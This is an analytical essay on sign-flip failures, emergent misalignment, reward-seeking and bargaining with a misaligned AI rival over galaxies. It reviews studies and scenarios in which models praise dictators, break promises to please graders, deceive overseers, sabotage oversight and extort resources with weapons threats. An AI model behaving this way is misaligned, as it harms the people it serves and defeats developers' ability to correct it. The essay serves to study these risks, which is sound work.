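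One apparent solution is to give the AI a decoy, a meaningless event that it ranks as the worst possible. Designers could do this by adding a term W to its utility function V, so that it maximises U = V + W. Yudkowsky's example of such an event is a particular long number being written on a piece of paper. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI would threaten to write the number down rather than to hurt people.

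This wouldn't work, because the AI would have a good reason to delete W. The AI would consider the piece of paper a catastrophe, but the number means nothing to anybody else, so the catastrophe could only happen because the AI's utility function singles it out. The AI could best prevent it by building a successor that doesn't care about the number, and that successor would have no decoy.

Yudkowsky then considers a repair to this patch. Designers could pick an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe anyway. Deleting W wouldn't prevent that event, so the AI would have less reason to delete it. Designers would need to set the weights carefully, so that the AI spends a little effort on preventing the event without neglecting everything else. This might be possible if the event is rare in nature but easy to mass-produce, so that preventing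 it takes little of a healthy AI's time while a sign-flipped AI spends all its time producing it.

His preferred solution is to keep any representation of the worst outcomes out of the AI. He argues that the first very powerful AIs should carry out limited tasks for their operators and not try to represent everything people value. Such an AI could avoid all side effects that its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need a description of the terrible ones to avoid them. If its training data needed labels for bad outcomes, people could give the same label to death and to everything worse than death. Flipping the sign would then lead to nothing worse than paperclips. The drawback is that developers couldn't ask an early AI to learn all human values, because anything that can identify the best outcomes can also identify the worst.

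One reader of the Yudkowsky entry objected that an AI like this would be indifferent between extinction and something much worse, and would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another found it hard to imagine learning what people value without also learning what they hate. For example, learning that people value being free of pain requires comparing that with being in pain. The second objection seems stronger now than it did in 2017, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of nearly everything people find horrible.

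Yudkowsky thinks so much caution is feasible because few possible goals lead to fates worse than death. Most simple utility functions imply rearranging the universe in a way that kills everyone. To do something worse, an AI has to want particular terrible outcomes. Designers can't keep an AI as far from causing ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is one simple failure away from destroying it. They can only try to prevent that failure, much as the makers of a calculator make sure that 17 + 17 doesn't come out as −34.

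The share of possible goals that involve misery depends on how an AI gets its goals. Very few of all possible utility functions have anything to do with misery, but the share is probably much larger among goals that an AI could put together from concepts in human writing. The experiments on trained models mostly concern goals of this second kind.

### The sign error of 2019

A sign flip has already happened on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, *r*, which scores a text by how much people would like it. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, which means that they trained the existing model further, to maximise

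R = *r* − β log(π/ρ).

In this formula, ρ is the probability of a continuation under the original model, π is its probability under the fine-tuned model, and β sets how much the difference matters. The second term penalizes drifting from the original model, which keeps the text readable.

During a reorganisation of the code, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, the model pursued negative sentiment in natural English. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output"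 and suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, as any worker at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

The episode supports Yudkowsky's worry about representing bad outcomes. The researchers had put explicit text at the bottom of the rating scale to keep the model from producing it, and this made it the model's target once the sign was flipped. But a scale for rating short passages captures far less than human values as a whole. Errors like this are also easy to notice, at least while a model is too weak to hide them or resist correction. A sign flip could produce a rival with a harmful goal only if it escaped notice until the AI was already powerful.

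### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also turn malicious without a sign error. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then started to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have generalised the intention behind the code. When training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

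In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. They also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning, in which the model tried different answers and received higher scores for wrong ones. It had no malicious text to copy. Because the scores alone were enough, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already contained some general representation of misalignment.

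They looked for it using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models even included references to a "bad boy persona".

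According to Wang and colleagues, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. If developers then train it on bad advice, the quickest way for it to fit the data may be to imitate more strongly a villain who would give such advice. Villains also do other bad things, so the model behaves worse in general. If this is right, an ordinary language model already contains the sort of description of evil that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of an AI.

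### The dispute over why it spreads

Nadaf's experiments support the explanation. Nadaf compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on identical replies when the instructions described the speaker as reckless and as careful. The difference formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects, even before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

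These striking numbers come from a single model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast that made the original experiment suggestive. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

The villains seem to come from the web. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. They found many stories and posts about villains, domination and harmful acts. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, turning up a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the web documents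 themselves mostly made the models incoherent, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI wrote from the same material produced misalignment of up to 10%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing villain to the role of the assistant rather than create a new one.

A related explanation is that being bad in general is easier to learn than being bad at only one task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that general badness is a more stable solution and fits the training data better. A model that gives terrible medical advice but is otherwise kind has to learn an exception that a generally bad model doesn't need.

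Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models instructed to adopt an evil persona showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by about half even though the content was the same. On their account, the malice is a habit that spreads to situations similar to the training data and weakens as the similarity decreases.

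Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to an unusual architecture, which limits how much the fine-tuning method can change. Domingues and colleagues still consider it an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly.

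### Does a cruel answer reveal a goal?

A model that says it wants to enslave humanity may not actually want to. A rival with a harmful goal would have to pursue roughly the same thing in different situations, make plans for it and keep it over time. The misaligned models mostly fail to meet the first requirement, consistency across situations. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. They chose questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that a model wouldn't vary just because it was confused or didn't care. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. The narrowly fine-tuned models were much less consistent, and the one trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked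 who it was.

Another model in the study had learned innocuous facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers had reported that it took on his persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. It seems to bring up Hitler in almost any context, which isn't the same as having his aims.

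When people ask misaligned models directly about their goals, the answers vary widely. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models said that without oversight they would pursue world domination, chaos, personal gain, self-preservation or the collection of all data. One wanted to promote fascism. Most of these goals are about power and resources, which are useful for nearly any goal, including worthless ones. Few are about making others suffer.

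What models say about themselves isn't reliable either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice described themselves as misaligned, which they were. Models trained on harmful security and legal data were among the worst behaved, yet consistently described themselves as aligned. (This would also make it harder to recognise a near-miss rival by asking it.)

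The measurements are also unreliable. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found a rate of about 6% in a model fine-tuned only on unpopular tastes in art and music. They point out that the same threatening sentence could come from a real internal goal, role-play, an ambiguous instruction or a learned habit such as finishing the task whatever the consequences.

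Wang and colleagues found that retraining GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of its misalignment. A goal that is so easy to remove seems unlikely to last until an AI reaches other galaxies. But a superintelligence might be able to resist retraining, which GPT-4o could not.

A malicious AI could still be coherent. The incoherence could come from crude fine-tuning on one narrow subject. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary data into the training of two models with politically slanted views on economics, the models became as consistent as the original model. Long and varied training might also make a model with cruel habits more consistent. The experiments show that training can activate concepts of cruelty by accident, which makes harmful goals seem more likely than if an AI drew its goals at random, but they don't show how likely a lasting harmful goal is.

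### Models that pursue the grade

There is better evidence that models learn to pursue proxies, things that went along with success in training but weren't what the developers wanted. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. For a language model, the obvious proxy is the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that wants to please the grader will behave identically to one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

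Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that care about their developers' wishes. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should do what the leadership wants in both cases.

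Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had become far more sensitive to the grader during training, and 14 coding tests showed a similar trend. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, extra training in cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

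Models sometimes express this attitude explicitly, as in an example published by OpenAI where a model reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Participants in the LessWrong discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes* disagree about how far the attitude extends. One side argues that everyday experience with models doesn't fit the idea that they seek reward all the time, while the other thinks the evidence for goal-seeking keeps growing.

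If a superintelligence kept a goal like this, the goal would probably be worthless. It might fill its galaxies with computers that record perfect scores, and defend them against anybody who could lower the scores. DeepCent-2's desire for the kind of information that once helped it solve training tasks is a similar proxy. Reinforcement learning routinely pushes models towards proxies, while the cruel models came from unusual data or from graders that rewarded wrong answers. On present evidence, ordinary training seems more likely to produce a worthless goal than a harmful one.

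But the o3 results don't show what the model ultimately wants. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect any other goal, including a harmful one, from retraining. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two. Proxies and malice may also overlap. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on coding problems scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

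A proxy can also involve minds. Because some graders are people, an AI might learn to value human approval. It might then want as many approving humans as possible, or something similar to humans that approves more reliably, like the office creatures in the race ending of *AI 2027*. An AI that cared only about these creatures' approval would have no reason to find out whether they were suffering.

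## Is giving resources to a worthless rival a waste?

If ordinary training is more likely to produce an AI that wants perfect scores than one that wants suffering, the most likely downside of a treaty is that many galaxies end up containing nothing of value. Suppose the rival makes its paperclips, or records its scores, without any suffering workers, so that its territory is no worse than empty space. Someone who still calls the deal a waste is comparing that territory with what else could have been there.

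### The price of a galaxy

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could have lived on the energy that goes unused until humanity settles space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star, the same figure Sotala and Gloor cite, and 10³⁸ for the supercluster. At about one life per century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. For readers who doubt that a computer can run a person, Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star and still puts the loss at more than ten trillion lives per second.

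The same method gives a rough estimate of what is lost by ceding a single galaxy. The 20 billion galaxies that Forethought counts as reachable contain about 10²² stars, or 500 billion per galaxy. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, an average galaxy could support 5 × 10²¹ people at a time, which is over 600 billion times the number alive today. On a linear view, each galaxy ceded means losing that many potential people, however many galaxies have already been ceded.

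Bostrom was writing about delay, whereas a treaty gives galaxies away permanently. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for expansion that fails or goes wrong, as it would if an asteroid killed everyone. A permanent loss is much larger than the loss from a delay of a few decades, which uses up very little of the billions of years that galaxies last. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On a linear view, ceding 1% of space forever is as bad as adding one percentage point to that risk, and ceding three quarters of space, as Elara-3 does, would be as bad as waiting 750 million years.

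Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. It also works for people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they don't think a good life counts for less because many others exist or because it comes later. It even works if only one important part of what they value keeps growing with resources.

Calling this a waste assumes that humanity would have used the galaxies well. William MacAskill, who co-wrote Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, puts the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at only 5% to 10% of what it could be. One reason is that the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than almost all the others. If so, a civilisation that kept a quarter of space and learned to use it four times as well would make up for everything it had ceded. The other three quarters would still be a loss, because it could have used them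 better too.

People who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway can most easily dismiss the argument, because to them a life that never begins is no loss to anyone. But Bostrom points out that they might want the galaxies for themselves. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, which suggests that extra wealth soon stops helping. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and much larger minds, and it isn't clear that those benefits would diminish in the same way.

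### When a small share is nearly enough

The first reply is that the loss may be tiny on a bounded view. In the trade that Forethought imagines, people with common-sense ideals keep only the Milky Way and hardly miss the other galaxies, which go to total utilitarians. They should hardly mind if a paperclip maximizer gets those galaxies instead. Even the quarter of space that Elara-3 keeps contains about five billion galaxies, more than half a galaxy for each person alive.

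The substitution leaves the utilitarians with nothing, however, whereas in the original example they get nearly everything they want. An aligned AI that bargains for all of humanity would be trading away galaxies that only some humans wanted. It could reduce the utilitarians' loss by giving them nearly all of humanity's remaining share, which the others wouldn't miss. But if that share is a quarter of space, the utilitarians still lose about three quarters of what they could have had.

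People who are satisfied with one galaxy today might later want more. Forethought suggests that as people become enormously rich, they will spend more on whichever of their desires is slowest to be satisfied. Some of those desires will be altruistic, but a person might also want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have a bigger galactic art installation than a rival. Superintelligent advisers might also persuade more people to adopt linear views. If the treaty is permanent, a generation that gives away space because it has enough could leave its descendants without space they badly want.

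A ceiling on value makes the ceded galaxies unimportant only if it is low and applies to the difference that humanity makes, not to the value of the whole universe. Forethought considers such views implausible. One problem is that they violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

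Forethought's other main objections to bounded views concern bad things. Views that score goods and bads separately are extremely sensitive to suffering, while views that first add them into one total can change their verdict abruptly. If a million galaxies of horrors were exactly balanced by many more galaxies of good things, the total would be zero, no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make the future count as mostly great. Neither problem arises with a strictly worthless rival, because it adds nothing good or bad. Bounded views are therefore easier to defend here than in Forethought's general discussion, as long as the rival's factories really are free of suffering.

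Many people will be unsure whether value is linear or bounded. Someone might give the linear view a one-third chance of being right and bounded views two thirds, and assume that on the bounded views a quarter of space is as good as all of it. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view, ceding three quarters of space preserves (0.25 + 1 + 1)/3, or 75%, of the expected value. If that difference is ten times as large on the linear view, ceding the same share preserves (2.5 + 1 + 1)/12, or about 38%.

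Forethought argues against giving every view the same stakes. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the equal-stakes rule, that discovery should have cut the influence of linear views on any ordinary decision to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be odd for a view on which scale matters to lose its influence because the universe turned out to be big. The linear view has more at stake than the bounded ones on the methods Forethought finds more plausible, so a person who thinks value is probably bounded may still have to treat the ceded galaxies as a serious loss.

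### Galaxies nobody could have kept

You can only waste something you had. Bostrom calls the universe's usable energy "our great common endowment", but the philosopher Carlsmith replies that distant galaxies are not, in any meaningful sense, ours. If the rival was going to take a galaxy anyway and could have held it, the treaty doesn't change what happens there. A woman who gives her wallet to an armed robber has lost her money, but it would be strange to say she wasted it.

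This seems right for galaxies that the rival could have taken by force. But a rival may be able to hurt people without being able to take anything. For example, an AI with no spacecraft but a stock of deadly viruses might demand half of space. Humanity could refuse and keep every galaxy, but a huge number of people would die. Forethought gives a smaller example. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a lot of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never been there.

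In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at 10% shortly before they obtain 75% of space. If each side's share had matched its chance of winning, they would have received about 10%, though this rule is crude because a war could also leave everybody with nothing. Still, most of their share looks like a ransom for human lives, made up of galaxies that humanity would probably have kept. Giving up those galaxies is a real loss, even if the fight would be bad enough to make the deal worthwhile.

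The robbery comparison also leaves out where the robber came from. As Carlsmith notes, people are creating these AIs themselves, without adequate care and for motives that aren't always admirable. How much the treaty must concede to the rival depends on the rival's power, which somebody gave it. Elara-3 can fairly say that it got what it could. OpenBrain can't use the same excuse, because it built Agent-4, and otherwise there would have been one less rival to give resources to.

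### The neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* suggests that what the rival does with its share may be none of our business, even if it makes pointless paperclips.

He imagines a liberal society much like ours with one extra group, the humans who like paperclips, which arose in the 1960s and has grown ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips. They fill their gardens and garages with neat stacks of boxes, and the richer ones own warehouses. Their neighbours also have odd habits, such as listening to noise music, collecting stamps, or watching bad television while drunk. A strict utilitarian would object to all of this, because each of these people could be producing more happiness. A liberal would leave them alone as long as they weren't breaking the law or hurting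 anybody.

Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. Wanting your neighbour not to steal your car isn't meddling, but wanting him to give up paperclips for Mozart is. Any theory that ranks whole worlds from better to worse, such as the linear view behind the charge of waste, will tend to produce meddling preferences, because a world includes what everyone does in their own space.

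He also separates two worries about paperclip maximizers that he raised in an earlier essay, *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. One is that they will kill everyone, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that they will gain control of the future and leave it with roughly zero value. The earlier essay reconstructs an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that AIs are no more likely than future humans to do either, and that fearing them more is just favouritism towards our own group.

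People have very strong norms about the first worry. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you have to. But you may not run over five people on the road, even if that is the only way to reach a hospital in time, because bystanders keep protections that attackers lose. The second worry involves no attack, so it doesn't justify the same response.

To test the second worry on its own, Carlsmith imagines that the paperclip lovers win. They are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and they grow rich through honest trades that leave other people richer too. Within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. They will never turn on anyone, and everyone else will keep an amount of space that is enormous by present standards, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

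Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a "catastrophic waste of potential". Tolerance is compatible with that view, because it only limits what other people may do to prevent the waste. In his comparison, they are like a country racing another to settle uninhabited land, not one fighting off an invasion. They may compete as hard as they like, but they may not use violence just because they have better plans for the land.

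### Where the tolerance stops

Parents may not torture their children, even in the privacy of their own home. Carlsmith expects the same rule to apply to digital minds once people can create them on home computers. Countries may also cross another country's border to stop atrocities there. In these cases, crossing a boundary is usually justified because someone on the other side is violating someone else's boundaries.

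Carlsmith draws on two examples from Yudkowsky. In the story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children, and decide to intervene by force. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up as a captive in a slow-moving alien civilisation with something like factory farming, and tried to persuade him to take it over. Carlsmith points out that both examples involve suffering. If the aliens were peaceful, suffered nothing and spent everything on paperclips, Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman could escape to another planet, but he shouldn't seize the aliens' factories and use them to produce fun.

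Carlsmith also distinguishes aliens who like something meaningless from aliens who like something "actively evil". Being nice, in his sense, means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, and helping them when doing so takes few resources. This niceness doesn't extend to sadists who want to use their gardens as torture chambers, or to people who demand to own suffering slaves.

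These limits match the line between worthless and harmful goals closely, but not exactly. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers are acceptable only because their piles involve no suffering or slavery. A rival that wanted the same paperclips but used frightened robots to mine the ore would not be protected, even though its goal was worthless rather than harmful. In the other direction, a liberal would probably treat the wish to keep lifeless planets untouched as a meddling preference and let the rival dismantle them.

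Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating a rival that isn't conscious, though tolerance might also seem pointless if there is nobody to tolerate. He imagines aliens who decide that humans don't matter because human minds lack some precise feature that the aliens call consciousness. We would want them to be more careful than that. He also thinks norms of cooperation exist partly so that agents with different aims can live together, which doesn't depend on whether the other party feels anything. This is a more persuasive reason not to attack a rival than to give it galaxies.

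### From a garden to most of the universe

Tolerance means respecting boundaries, such as those of a neighbour's garden, but most of the galaxies in a treaty belong to nobody yet, and the treaty sets the boundaries. An aligned AI could therefore promise never to interfere with the rival's paperclips and still bargain hard to keep the rival's share as small as possible. Carlsmith admits he has no settled account of when something becomes someone's, or of whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help a multitude of poor staple lovers.

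Scale also matters. Humanity would have plenty of room in five billion galaxies, but the people who would have lived in the other fifteen billion will never exist. Liberal norms barely cover such people, and Bostrom's argument is almost entirely about them. Carlsmith can therefore defend the paperclip lovers' rights and still think the result a catastrophe. He adds that a minimal liberalism, which protects property and enforces the law, is compatible with a future in which love, joy and even consciousness have disappeared. To prevent that, agents who care about these things need enough power to preserve them.

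This tolerance is much harder to extend to an AI that obtained its share by threatening to attack. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers gained everything through informed, voluntary trades that benefited the other side, and he stresses that he isn't predicting misaligned AIs will behave this way. Agent-4 and Deep-2 built up conventional and biological weapons and offered not to use them, so they fall under the first worry, with the people who break into your house. Humanity may be wise to give them resources, and may have good reasons to keep its word afterwards, but this isn't the tolerance we show for a neighbour's hobby. DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027* is only a slightly better candidate for tolerance. It makes no open threat, but it deceives its overseers and helps to plan a coup.

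Some AIs might deserve a share of resources even if they threaten no one. Yudkowsky once proposed that an aligned superintelligence should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Carlsmith sees no good reason to consider only humanity's wishes if the world already contains intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally. The obvious reason to exclude these AIs is that their values would make the future worse by our standards, but that would also exclude many humans. Giving such AIs galaxies would be neither a waste nor a ransom, even if the AIs filled them with paperclips, though Carlsmith doesn't say how many galaxies they should get. Agent-4 might later create AIs that had never threatened anybody and only wanted to make paperclips in peace. They would have a much better claim to tolerance than Agent-4 does, but they would be living in galaxies that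 Agent-4 had extorted.

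## When does a deal beat a fight, and how does harm change the answer?

If the rival's goal is harmful, ceding a galaxy means the aligned AI loses the good it could have done there and the rival does harm there instead. Both are reasons to fight, but if the aligned AI loses the war, the rival gets everything. A small model helps compare the two risks. It is an illustration and isn't from the literature, though its structure comes from standard work on bargaining and war.

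### The smallest acceptable share

We count all the resources within reach as 1. Each unit the aligned AI uses is worth +1, and each unit the rival uses is worth −*h*. The harm rate *h* is the harm the rival does with one unit of resources, divided by the good the aligned AI would do with it, so *h* is zero if the rival's goal is worthless. For now, we assume that value is linear in resources.

If the two sides fight, the aligned AI wins with probability *p*. War destroys a fraction *d* of all resources, and the winner takes the rest. If they make a deal, the aligned AI gets a share *s* and the rival gets everything else. The deal is worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*h*, and the war is worth (1 − *d*)[*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*] on average. The deal is at least as good as the war when

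*s* ≥ (1 − *d*)*p* + *d* · *h*/(1 + *h*).

The fraction *h*/(1 + *h*) is the break-even share, at which the good in one part of the universe cancels the harm in the other. The smallest acceptable share is therefore a weighted average of the chance of winning and the break-even share, and a more destructive war puts more weight on the break-even share.

The rival makes a similar calculation. Suppose it cares only about its own territory. It expects (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) from a war and will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of everything, the rival insists on at least 40%, so the aligned AI can get at most 60%. The table shows what happens at those odds as the rival becomes more harmful. The best deal is the one that gives the aligned AI 60%.

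| Harm rate *h* | Smallest acceptable share | Room for agreement | Value of war | Value of the best deal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −3.2 | −3.0 |

The room for agreement is *d*/(1 + *h*), which shrinks as *h* grows but never reaches zero. So if the rival is indifferent to human projects, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, however harmful the rival is. But at *h* = 9, even the best deal is only slightly better than war, and it is still three times as bad as a universe full of utopias would be good. An empty universe, worth 0, would be far better than either the deal or war.

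A split is worse than an empty universe whenever *h* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, Elara-3 accepts a 25% share, which puts the threshold at one third. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 did half as much harm per galaxy as humanity did good, it would have been better if nobody had left Earth.

If Elara-3's rivals had only the 10% chance of taking over that they gave themselves, and Elara-3 would win otherwise, then signing for a 25% share beats war only if the war would destroy at least 72% of all resources, even if the rivals' goals are worthless rather than harmful. It is hard to see how a war on Earth could destroy that much of the resources in billions of galaxies. Elara-3's better reason for signing is to avoid the deaths a war would cause, which the model leaves out. If *h* is above one third, no amount of destruction makes a 25% share acceptable in the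 model, because the chance of winning and the break-even share are both above 25%.

### When harm makes no difference

If war destroys nothing, *d* is zero and the rule becomes *s* ≥ *p*, which doesn't depend on the harm rate. So an aligned AI with an even chance of winning should accept half of space whether the other side is a torturer or a paperclip maximizer.

A 50% chance that the rival takes everything carries the same expected harm as a certainty that it takes half. Fighting at those odds leaves the average harm the same but concentrates it in the cases where the aligned side loses. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) makes the same point about worthless goals. If a paperclip maximizer is twice as powerful as a staple maximizer, and neither minds risk, both are indifferent between splitting the universe two to one and fighting for all of it at those odds.

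Harm matters only because some of the resources that peace saves from destruction will go to the rival. If *h* is high enough, the aligned AI would rather have the saved resources destroyed than shared. At even odds this happens once *h* is above 1, and a more destructive war is then better than a less destructive one. This unpleasant conclusion depends on counting only resources, which leaves out what the war does to people living near the fighting.

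### When there is nothing to trade

A rival may also dislike what humans do with their share. Let *k* be the mirror image of *h*: the harm, by the rival's values, that the aligned side does with one unit of resources, divided by the good the rival would do with it. The rival then accepts any *s* up to (1 − *d*)*p* + *d*/(1 + *k*), and the room for agreement is

*d*(1 − *hk*) / [(1 + *h*)(1 + *k*)].

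This is positive only if *hk* is less than 1. After a sign flip, the rival's values are the exact opposite of human values. If it does nine times as much harm with a galaxy as humanity does good, then by its own values humanity does a ninth as much harm as it does good. Whatever *h* is, *k* is 1/*h*, so *hk* is exactly 1. That leaves no room for a deal, because any change that pleases one side displeases the other by the same amount.

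Bargaining with the sign-flipped AI is impossible because its interests are exactly opposed to humanity's, and this would be true even if it could cause little suffering. A rival that did a hundred times as much harm but was indifferent to humans could still gain from a deal.

When *hk* is above 1, the two sides can't agree on any way to divide all of space, but they can agree to leave some of it empty. If *h* and *k* are both 2 and each side fills one galaxy, each gains one unit of value from its own galaxy and loses two from the other's, so both would prefer to leave the two galaxies empty. A sign-flipped rival wouldn't agree even to this, since it would want compensation for every galaxy of suffering it gave up.

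Other near misses could be much easier to bargain with, because *k* can be negative. The AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example might see some value in a galaxy of healthy minds. Suppose its own galaxies are as bad as human ones are good, and it values a human galaxy half as much as one of its own. At even odds, with a fifth of everything at risk, it would let the aligned AI have up to 80% of space. The room for agreement is 30% of space, compared with 20% for a paperclip maximizer, even though the latter does no harm.

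### Why they might fight anyway

The model is a variant of one that political scientists use to explain wars between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from what Powell (2006) calls the inefficiency puzzle: since war uses up resources, both sides should prefer some settlement reached in advance. In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 makes both better off.

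In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war to the two states are *c*_A and *c*_B, both would rather accept any share for A between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B than fight. Fearon assumes that the states don't like gambling over the outcome, that they can divide the thing in dispute, and that both costs are positive. The last assumption seems safe for states, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake.

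It fails for an aligned AI that faces a sufficiently harmful rival. In the small model, the aligned side's cost of war is *d*[*p* − *h*/(1 + *h*)], which is negative when *h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The destruction is then a net gain for the aligned AI, even though it doesn't enjoy fighting. Fearon's conclusion still holds as long as the two sides' costs sum to more than zero. At *h* = 9, the costs are −0.08 for the aligned side and +0.10 for its rival, which gives the sliver of 0.02 in the table.

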